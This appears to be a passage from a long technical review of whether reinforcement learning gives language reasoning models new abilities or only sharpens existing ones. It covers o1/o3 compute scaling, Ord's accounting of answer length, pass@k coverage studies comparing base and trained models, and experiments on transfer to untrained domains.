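Scores in physics rose almost as much as in mathematics, while scores in biology hardly changed. People who compared answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an earlier release of the same model, strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Both views can explain the pattern. Physics problems resemble the mathematics that o1 presumably practised on, so heuristics learned from one would help with the other. General problem-solving would also help more in physics, where problems tend to need a derivation, than in biology, where a question may depend on one fact the model either knows or doesn't. OpenAI did not say what it had trained o1 on, so the table is not enough to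 tell which view is right.

The most influential part of the announcement was a pair of charts showing o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with the compute used for RL and the compute used for each answer. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so accuracy rises linearly while compute rises exponentially, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* points out. ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people, found that o1 needed 70 hours for 400 of them, while GPT-4o needed 30 minutes.

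Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, measured the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). Multiplying test-time compute by 100 raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, or about nine percentage points per doubling. Multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

A chart like this looks like steady progress, but Ord cautions in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought, that the logarithmic axis is easy to overlook. The shape of the curve is also weak evidence about how the model reasons. A program that guessed blindly at a problem and had a perfect checker would raise its chance of success from 20% to 80% by making about seven times as many guesses. On a set of problems of very different difficulty, its average success rate would climb more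 slowly, and could look like a straight line over a factor of 100 in guesses. Blind repetition is a poor description of o1, but the evidence for that is the comparison with GPT-4o, which gained little from 64 attempts, rather than the shape of o1's curve.

### Programming contests, with and without a designed search

In February 2025 OpenAI tested whether a model could do without the kind of hand-designed search used in earlier systems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two OpenAI systems on Codeforces contests and the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students.

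The first system, o1-ioi, was o1 with extra RL on programming problems and a selection procedure that people had written for the contest. The IOI has a maximum score of 600 points, and its problems are divided into subtasks. For each subtask, the system generated 10,000 candidate programs. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and discard any that broke the problem's rules. The procedure ran every candidate on 256 of these inputs and grouped candidates that gave identical outputs. It ranked the groups by a learned quality score and by failures on the tests, with weights tuned on earlier olympiads, then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

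The second system was o3, o1's successor, which was trained with more RL and used no such procedure. The researchers gave it the whole problem, sampled 1,024 answers, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, no designed selection | 1807 | 156 (50 random submissions) |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | – |
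| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, 10,000 submissions allowed | – | 362.14 |
| o3, no designed selection | 2724 | 395.64 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360, so o3 would have won gold within the usual submission limit. The model that competed live, o1-ioi, finished in the middle of the field. Its result with 10,000 submissions shows that its candidates already included programs good enough for gold, but the selection procedure, which had taken people considerable effort to build, could not reliably pick them out.

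A published trace shows part of what o3 did instead. After writing a fast solution to a problem about strings, o3 checked it without being told to. It wrote a second program that tried every possibility, which is slow but easy to get right, and compared the two programs' outputs on small random inputs. OpenAI wrote that such techniques "served as a more than adequate replacement" for the hand-designed pipeline.

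This is some of the best early evidence for the general-procedure view. The computer runs both programs, so any mismatch is real and not something the model made up. The check works for nearly any contest problem that has small cases, whatever the subject, and it is recognisably the same idea as trying the counting method on two-digit numbers.

Human contestants, however, use the same trick, which they call stress testing, and have described it in many tutorials, so o3 may have learned when to use a familiar routine. Nobody ran o3 with its self-tests switched off, so we don't know how much of the gain they account for; o3 had much more RL than o1-ioi and may simply have written better programs. For the IOI problems, OpenAI used a later version of o3 than for Codeforces, trained on fresher data, though still from before the contest. OpenAI also used a selection rule, though a very simple one,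 submitting the 50 of 1,024 answers that had used the most compute. The study does establish that a model with enough RL can outscore a weaker model that uses an elaborate search, but it did not test self-checking outside programming.

Researchers kept using designed search afterwards. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used clustering and ranking much like o1-ioi's to bring the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) adds a test-time refinement loop to models already trained with SFT and RL. Designed search therefore still seems to improve results beyond what models gain from the search they learn through RL.

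### Longer answers or better ones

A reasoning model beats its base model partly because it writes more and partly because it makes better use of what it writes. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the two. He needed a pair of models where one came from the other, and took Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its likely base. (This is not a base model in the strict sense, as it had already been through ordinary training as an assistant.)

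He plots the reasoning model's scores at several answer lengths, draws a line through them, and reads off the score at the length the older model used. The gap between that score and the older model's actual score is the gain from better answers, and any further rise along the line is the gain from longer ones.

| Benchmark | Total gain (points) | Better at equal length | From longer answers | Share from length |
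|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had analysed the same two models and found a roughly even split. They estimated that the older model would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match the newer one, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Then they compared Claude 3.7 with its extended thinking on and off, and credited training with the gain that remained when thinking was off. But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord counts those extra tokens as length, so he attributes a smaller share of the gain to training. His accounting seems better here, although it relies on a straight line through a few points and a guess about which model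 came from which. Scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line must fail somewhere. Ord therefore also tried S-shaped curves for the mock AIME, and the gain from length was still larger than the gain from training.

As Ord himself says, RL taught the model to keep working productively through a trace 30 times as long, which the older model could not have used. His split describes where the extra points appear but doesn't identify what caused them, so it doesn't show that RL did little.

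If RL had mainly sharpened the individual steps, short answers should have improved noticeably, but they improved by only 4 to 9 points (the middle column). This small gain fits the view that the steps stayed much the same and the model got better at stringing them together. It also fits the view that the model learned a general method of trying, testing and backing out, since that method needs room and would help little in a short answer. Ord's numbers are therefore evidence against the idea that RL taught many sharper tricks for single steps, but they don't distinguish between the other two views.

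In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord separately argues that RL makes models deep but narrow. Pre-training gives a model around 3 bits of information per token. RL with a right-or-wrong check gives at most 1 bit per answer, or 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token trace. He suspects that with so little information, a model can get very good at the tasks it trains on without improving much at others.

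R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, which produced about 5.3 million correctness verdicts and therefore at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. By comparison, Ord estimates that the 14.8 trillion tokens of its pre-training carried about 44 trillion bits. R1-Zero's knowledge of mathematics therefore did not come from the verdicts. This does not obviously favour the view that its abilities are narrow, because a large stock of separate new heuristics would take a lot of information to specify, while a general habit such as testing a method on a small case before trusting it takes very little. The same numbers could be a sign that RL taught a few broad habits to a model that already had the rest. Ord acknowledges that such limits matter less than they first appear to, since some bits are worth much more than others.

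Later progress did not come only from longer answers. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 matched that score in December with about 5 million. Changes in pre-training may explain some of the reduction. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a model that uses more compute because it takes on larger tasks is not scaling up in Ord's sense. By that argument, a model's cost is best judged against what a person would charge for the same task.

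### Scores as curves

If accuracy depends this strongly on computation, a single score for a model is incomplete. Noam Brown made this case in a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and at more length in *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), an episode of the podcast No Priors. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which on release looked only a few points better than GPT-5.4 on the usual benchmark tables. GPT-5.4 had thought for much longer to get its scores, and at equal thinking time GPT-5.5 was well ahead. Anyone can also make a model look better by running it five times and letting a judge choose the best answer.

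Brown wants evaluators either to fix a budget in advance or to plot performance against computation, instead of letting each model run until its score stops rising, as people often suggest. He says that approach worked for GPT-3, which gained little from extra time, but that current models with suitable software around them can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks. The same applies to tests of dangerous abilities, since a model with a $10,000 budget can do things that it cannot do with $10.

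McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute have since drawn such curves. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), they gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, far above the usual limits. The institute reports in a post on the results, *More compute, more capability*, that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. Newer models generally gained more from a larger budget than older ones. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably handle tasks in a computer-security suite that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could handle tasks that take about four hours.

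Extra tokens did not improve scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. The institute's explanation is that computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model giving medical advice has no such test to run, so even a perfectly general habit of checking helps less there.

Some of the gain elsewhere came from telling the model whether its answers were correct. In half of the runs by McFadyen and colleagues, the software did this after each submission and allowed up to 999 submissions. The feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. A curve from those runs therefore reflects both the model's ability to find an answer and the help of being told when it had found one.

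## April 2025 onward: does training add solutions the base model could not find?

RL can reinforce only solutions that a model already writes at least occasionally. A reasoning model might therefore have no solutions available that its base model lacked, and just produce the good ones more often. In April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested this idea by letting base models try each problem as many as 1,024 times. With enough attempts, the base models solved more problems than the reasoning models trained from them. The result started a debate about what such a test measures and whether longer or better-designed training would change the result.

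### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it is also called coverage, and researchers use it to estimate which problems a model can solve at all.

Suppose that a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test per attempt. After RL, it solves half of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest. If the chance of success per attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives these scores:

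| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 15 times as high as the base model. With 35 or more attempts, the base model scores higher, because the trained model can no longer solve half of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

Nobody knows the true p, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked from the n would include a correct one. This is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four sampled answers is correct, the estimated pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Finding no correct answers does not prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 256 times in a row about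 8% of the time.

### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, and versions of each that another group had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. They also included two models known for strong AIME results, two programming models and one that solves geometry problems from pictures. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K's word problems to the AIME. Each base model got the same instructions as its trained version, with no worked examples.

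The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a set of 272 questions, many of them from physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On the AIME, the RL-trained models lost an initial lead of almost 30 points. The pattern was the same in programming and geometry.

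The lists of solved problems also suggest that RL adds few new solutions. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of 51 programming problems, the model before RL solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, only one of which was new.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it throughout training on another 821 from the same collection.

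| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new problems, and coverage of the new problems fell by more than 4 points. Some of the drop in coverage therefore seems to come from training too long on a small set of problems. Three of the six RL algorithms compared kept coverage of the new problems level with the base model's or slightly above it, though none raised it by even one point.

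The same ceiling did not apply to distillation. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate R1's traces, and the resulting model solved more problems than its base model at every k. So a network of that size could solve more problems than the base model did, and it could learn to do so from a teacher.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write. On two AIME problems, they found that the base model assigned the trained model's traces about the same probability as its own most likely traces. They argue that programs such as AlphaGo Zero could start with random play and find good moves by chance, but that language models can't do the same because sensible solutions are so rare among all possible texts. A language model finds them only by staying close to what it learned in pre-training, which RL then rewards.

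This is evidence against the stronger form of the general-procedure view, which implies that training adds solutions the base model could not assemble. The lost problems are also hard to reconcile with the idea that RL taught a general method of trying, testing and backing out. Such a method should help most on problems where the base model sometimes has the right idea, but the trained models lost some of those. Reduced variety might explain the losses, since RL makes a model's answers more alike. Yue and colleagues tested this by sampling the trained model more randomly until its output was as varied as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

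### Lucky answers

Every answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get at least one correct answer on about 64% of the problems. A base model's wrong reasoning does not end in random numbers, but at these sample sizes a correct final answer is weak evidence that the model solved the problem unless someone has read the reasoning.

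Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, reading every trace that ended in the right answer. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems had at least one sound trace, against 23 of 25 for the trained model. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could often guess without working through them, which left 18 of 30. The base model then had a sound trace for five of six such problems (they set aside a seventh as unclear), and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where an answer has to pass every test and so can hardly be right by luck.

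One of the AIME traces that the paper prints as a correct solution reaches the right answer only because two arithmetic errors cancel. In the problem, all 900 residents of a town own candy hearts, and some also own a diamond ring, golf clubs or a spade. They own 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 = 2,024 items, with 437 residents owning exactly two kinds and 234 owning exactly three. If X residents own all four, then 900 = 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X, so X is 73. On its first attempt, Qwen2.5-7B, with no RL, wrote the right equation but made an arithmetic error and got a negative number of people. It wrote that this was impossible, started again and reached another contradiction. On its third attempt it used 1,924 items instead of 2,024 and added 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905, which still gave 73.

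The trace contains a real check, because the impossible result changed what the model did next, so a model can check its work before any RL. But a strict examiner would not accept the solution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such cases inflate the base models' coverage. They count a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the reasoning several times per trace. By this count, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

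Wen and colleagues also proved that if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, GRPO favours sound traces on average, even though it rewards only the answer. That fits their AIME result. However, the models hardly differed on two easier sets of problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. They suggest this is because it was trained only on mathematics with whole-number answers, while Minerva has a lot of physics and free-form answers. They tested one pair of models, and their judge required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, which counts against a base model that skips steps. Luck probably explains a good part of the base models' late lead on the AIME, but it can't explain the programming results.

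### One success in hundreds of attempts

Finding a sound solution only once in 300 attempts may seem like a weak ability. Yue and colleagues concede that random tokens would eventually spell out a proof given an astronomical number of attempts, but argue that ordinary computers can easily make 128 or 1,024 attempts.

A rare success is useful only if something can pick it out. A student with an exam question gains nothing from a model that is right once in 300 attempts, because the student can't tell the right answer from the other 299. GPT-4o's small gain from 64 votes on the AIME suggests that voting does not help either. An automatic checker does help. For example, OpenAI's o1-ioi would have won an olympiad gold medal if the rules had allowed 10,000 submissions per problem.

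Rare successes are good evidence of where a reasoning model's solutions come from. If a base model produces a sound 20-step solution even once in a few hundred attempts, it has put those steps in a workable order without any reward for doing so. Finding no successes is much weaker evidence. As in Byrnes's example of a 20-step problem, a model can become far more successful just by making fewer mistakes at steps it already knew. If training raises the chance of getting each of the 20 steps right from 65% to 85%, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts (pass@128) goes from 2% to 99%, which looks like a new ability on a coverage chart. Growth in coverage, which some experiments did find, is therefore not enough to show that RL taught a new method.

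### Longer training on more kinds of problem

An obvious objection to Yue and colleagues was that their models had trained too briefly and on too little data. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. Their starting model had already been distilled from R1's traces, so it was not strictly a base model.

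Models tend to collapse into giving a few answers during long RL runs, so the company's researchers sampled at a high temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more common) and left out problems that the model always or never solved. They also penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy, and replaced that copy with a newer one whenever progress stalled. Average accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The researchers called the method ProRL and claimed that it had found solutions entirely absent from the starting model. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded every time, while the starting model failed however often they sampled it.

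Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning where to put the answer. The starting model scored badly even on simple arithmetic because it wrote its answers in the usual notation for math problems, while the puzzle checker looked for them between special tags. On harder categories, including some games, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which *Scaling Up RL* attributes to missing skills or background knowledge.

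Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about new solutions much more strictly in *The Invisible Leash?*. They clarified the instructions, accepted answers in other formats, and sampled up to 16,384 answers per question. Four of the researchers had worked on the NVIDIA model. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Attempts per question | Starting model | After prolonged RL |
|---|---|---|---|
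| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Graph colouring requires the model to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. After RL the model did this almost every time, and the starting model could also solve every question, given enough attempts. Overall, a later version of the NVIDIA model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance would produce some gains and losses between any two rounds of sampling, but not such a lopsided result.

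On three kinds of puzzle, though, including a one-dimensional pattern puzzle and colouring networks of 20 points, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that these puzzles need several operations that the starting model could perform separately but rarely combined in one answer. If so, RL taught the model to coordinate them, which is close to the middle position in the dispute, that the steps come from earlier training and RL improves their timing.

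They also improved on the comparison with distillation, in which the two models had learned from different data, by using the same base model and the same mathematics problems for both SFT and RL. SFT kept or raised coverage on all six tests, while RL lowered it on four. On Minerva, RL scored 40.8% on the first attempt and SFT scored 36.0%. After 256 attempts, SFT had reached 66.9% and RL 55.2%, below the base model's 63.2%.

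### Where pre-training left room

New abilities are hard to identify in mathematics because base models have already trained on so much of it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by building small models from scratch at Carnegie Mellon University, so they knew exactly what data each model had trained on. (Xiang Yue is not the Yang Yue of the Tsinghua study.) Their problems were stories, such as one about the animals in a zoo, in which some quantities depend on others. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations needed. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO. A solution counted only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

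On problems of up to 10 operations, RL raised accuracy on a single attempt but left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues had found. The pre-trained model occasionally solved problems of 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those of 15 to 20. Training on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on these harder problems by as much as 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were well inside the familiar range or far beyond it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds real ability when pre-training has left room for it and the training problems are difficult but not out of reach.

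They also asked what a model needs before RL can carry a skill into a new setting, such as from zoos to schools. When the new setting was missing from pre-training, or made up only 0.1% of it, RL failed to transfer the skill. When it made up 1%, all of it easy two-operation problems, RL on both settings taught the model to solve problems of up to 20 operations in the new one. So a little basic knowledge of a subject may be enough for RL to build on, but RL failed without it.

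The experiment also tested mid-training, an intermediate stage of ordinary next-token training on problems like those the model will see in RL. With the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by RL scored 10.8 points higher than RL alone on the hardest problems.

These are among the cleanest results on the question, though they come from a very small model and an artificial kind of problem. The harder problems needed the same operations as the easy ones in longer chains, so some of the growth in coverage could come from more reliable steps, as in the 20-step calculation. But Zhang and colleagues found that successful solutions to the harder problems had structures less like those the model had encountered in the familiar setting, so it was at least combining old steps in new ways.

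Evidence from a larger model is weaker. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the model solved 77 of 100 such questions before RL and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. On a control test in mathematics, which was not part of the training, it gained three and lost three, so the net gain of four on the search questions is hard to interpret. The difference between RL and imitation was larger, as a version trained by SFT on worked examples for the same 200 training questions solved only 73. This is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found for SFT in mathematics.

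### Helping the model past problems it never solves

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong, so a model learns little from problems just beyond its reach. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed a training method to address this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sample each training problem 256 times to measure its difficulty for the current model. A teacher then writes solutions to 20 problems, half of which the model rarely solves and half of which it just fails to solve. The model is trained to imitate these solutions, then trained with ordinary RL on problems in a difficulty range chosen for its new level. This cycle runs three times.

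Across five starting models and three mathematics tests, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. There were 538 cases in which a starting model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts, and 226 of them became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell to 350, so another 38 that were solvable before must have become unsolved.

The teacher's solutions make it difficult to credit RL with the gain, since distillation was already known to raise coverage. But there were only about 60 of them, far too few to teach the model each new problem separately, which suggests that RL helped the model apply something useful from them to other problems. The starting scores raise a more serious doubt. One of the five models was the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues had relied on to judge AIME solutions. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, it solved none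 of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. These scores are implausibly low, most likely because the tests cut off the model's answers or failed to parse them. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish in time.

### Small experiments and large companies

All of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters. In the run that Yue and colleagues tracked step by step, the model generated about 460,000 answers. R1-Zero, which had over 90 times as many parameters, learned from 5.3 million. Some leading companies have reportedly spent as much computation on RL as on pre-training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would let a model surpass its base model.

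More training is not enough by itself to expand coverage. Coverage fell as their run went on, and NVIDIA's much longer run still lost more problems than it gained. Wu and colleagues also saw coverage of olympiad problems fall, from 88.0% to 79.7%, over 300 steps of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Model size may matter more. The two 14-billion-parameter models they tested lost only 23 questions each, while one gained 8 and the other 16, so RL barely changed the models' coverage.

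The best argument that large-scale RL differs in kind from small-scale RL comes from the Carnegie Mellon result. If a model improves most on problems at the edge of its ability, then each improvement moves the edge, and problems that once gave no reward begin to give some. A company with millions of problems of every difficulty can keep giving the model new ones at the edge for months, while a university run on 2,000 fixed problems soon has none left. After enough rounds, the model might solve problems that the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts, even if no single round added much.

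Outsiders cannot check this for OpenAI's models because the company does not publish their base models. They can make the same comparison for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, since DeepSeek has released both it and its base model, but this requires sampling a 671-billion-parameter model hundreds of times per problem.

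## Mid-2025 onward: do gains carry over to untrained domains?

Coverage measures what a model can do on the kind of problem it trained on, so a trick that works only in competition mathematics would raise it just as a general method would. To test whether a model has learned a general method, researchers train it in one domain, test it in others, and subtract the base model's scores on the same tests.

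Since mid-2025, several groups have tested whether gains carry over to untrained domains, and their main results disagree. Some found that training on mathematics alone improves programming, science and planning, while others found that the gains disappear outside the training domain. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the models the groups started with and how they scored answers.

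### What can look like transfer

A score in an untrained domain can rise even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve. Suppose a base model solves 40% of the problems in an untrained domain but puts its answer where the checker looks only half the time. It scores 20%. RL in any domain rewards only answers the checker can read, so the model soon learns to finish with a clear one. If it then does this 95% of the time in the untrained domain, it scores 38% while still solving 40% of the problems.

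Answer length has a similar effect. Training may raise a model's score by teaching it to write more, which gives it extra computation, or to stop sooner, so that more of its answers fit within the fixed token limit that tests usually set.

In these experiments, an "untrained" domain is one that was absent from the RL, but the base model's pre-training data may have covered it extensively. If RL on logic puzzles makes a model better at algebra, the model learned the algebra itself in pre-training and learned at most how to use it from the puzzles.

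The choice of starting model can also hide transfer. A model that already writes long, careful traces may have learned the general habits before the experiment began, so the extra training would add mostly domain-specific skills.

### Mathematics alone, by RL and by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. In most of them, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. Gains carried over more in models trained by RL than in those trained by SFT, regardless of size or family. But the models differed in their training data and in many other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison.

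They trained Alibaba's base model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once by SFT on a larger Qwen model's correct solutions and once by RL. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
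| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

RL and SFT improved mathematics almost equally. RL also improved programming and left instruction following intact, while SFT damaged both. Planning improved so much under both methods that the base model was probably failing for some trivial reason, such as the format of its answers.

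That one test also distorts the paper's summary measure, the Transferability Index. Huan and colleagues divide each test's gain by the base model's score, average these relative gains over the tests outside mathematics, divide by the average for mathematics, and multiply by 100. A test with a very low starting score therefore counts far more than the others, and planning supplies about 87% of the RL model's total for reasoning outside mathematics. The paper gives an index of 80 for RL and 69 for SFT, but recalculating from its reported scores gives 84 and 86. Without the planning test, the recalculated values are about 15 and 0. RL did transfer better than SFT, but its transfer to other kinds of reasoning was modest.

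Huan and colleagues also checked how far each trained model had moved from the base model. For every token a trained model wrote, they looked up how highly the base model would have ranked it. In an answer to a riddle about the weights of imaginary creatures, only 15 of the RL model's tokens had changed rank, among them "Now", "define" and "add". The SFT model had 390 such tokens, partly because it wrote more. Asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model filled its reasoning with "Wait" and "Hmm". The RL model mostly wrote what the base model would have written, with changes at a few points, as one would expect if RL mainly taught it when to use steps it already had.

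### Learning from one's own samples

Unlike SFT, RL uses a reward and trains the model on text it wrote itself. Researchers call training on the model's own text "on-policy" and training on someone else's text "off-policy". The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer to on-policy training, whether the learning signal is a reward or supervision.

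Experiments with on-policy distillation also support this. In this method, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token, so the student imitates the teacher but only in situations the student reached itself. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, trained students only on mathematics problems and found that they also improved at programming. When teacher and student shared a base model, the student nearly matched the teacher at programming, doing about as well as if it had trained on programming problems. When the teacher came from a different base model, students improved mainly in the domain they trained on.

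Two details suggest that the mathematics itself taught the students little about programming. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful for training as problems it always solved. And when the teacher was worse at science than the student, training on mathematics made the student worse at science. The student seems to have become more like the teacher, a closely related model, in both its strengths and its weaknesses. This is transfer in the sense that matters to a developer, but it does not require a general method of solving problems.

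In *ROSS* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model was trained further on its own mathematics samples and improved on every programming and instruction-following test the researchers used. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers did even better on those tests, so the gains don't require a reward signal.

Off-policy SFT may also be less harmful than the comparison above suggests. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that performance in other domains first falls during SFT and later recovers, so some reported failures come from stopping too early. The effects of RL also depend on the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many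 other tasks one got better where the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to training changing each model's preferences among strategies it already had.

### When the gains disappear

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Huan and colleagues. They compared 18 open models trained by RL with the models those were trained from, on 16 tests of mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, the RL-trained models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere.

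Results varied widely around these averages. Only ten of the 18 models improved in their own training domains, and six improved outside them. One 7-billion-parameter programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in both. Some of the training recipes were evidently poor, so their results are weak evidence about what RL can teach.

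Hu and colleagues therefore trained three models of their own with identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from either mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive subjects. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 on average elsewhere. It improved at programming, but both it and the programming model got worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. The gap between trained and untrained domains widened at first during training, then levelled off.

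Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over only between domains with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by strict steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. Their conclusion is close to what the many-heuristics view predicts.

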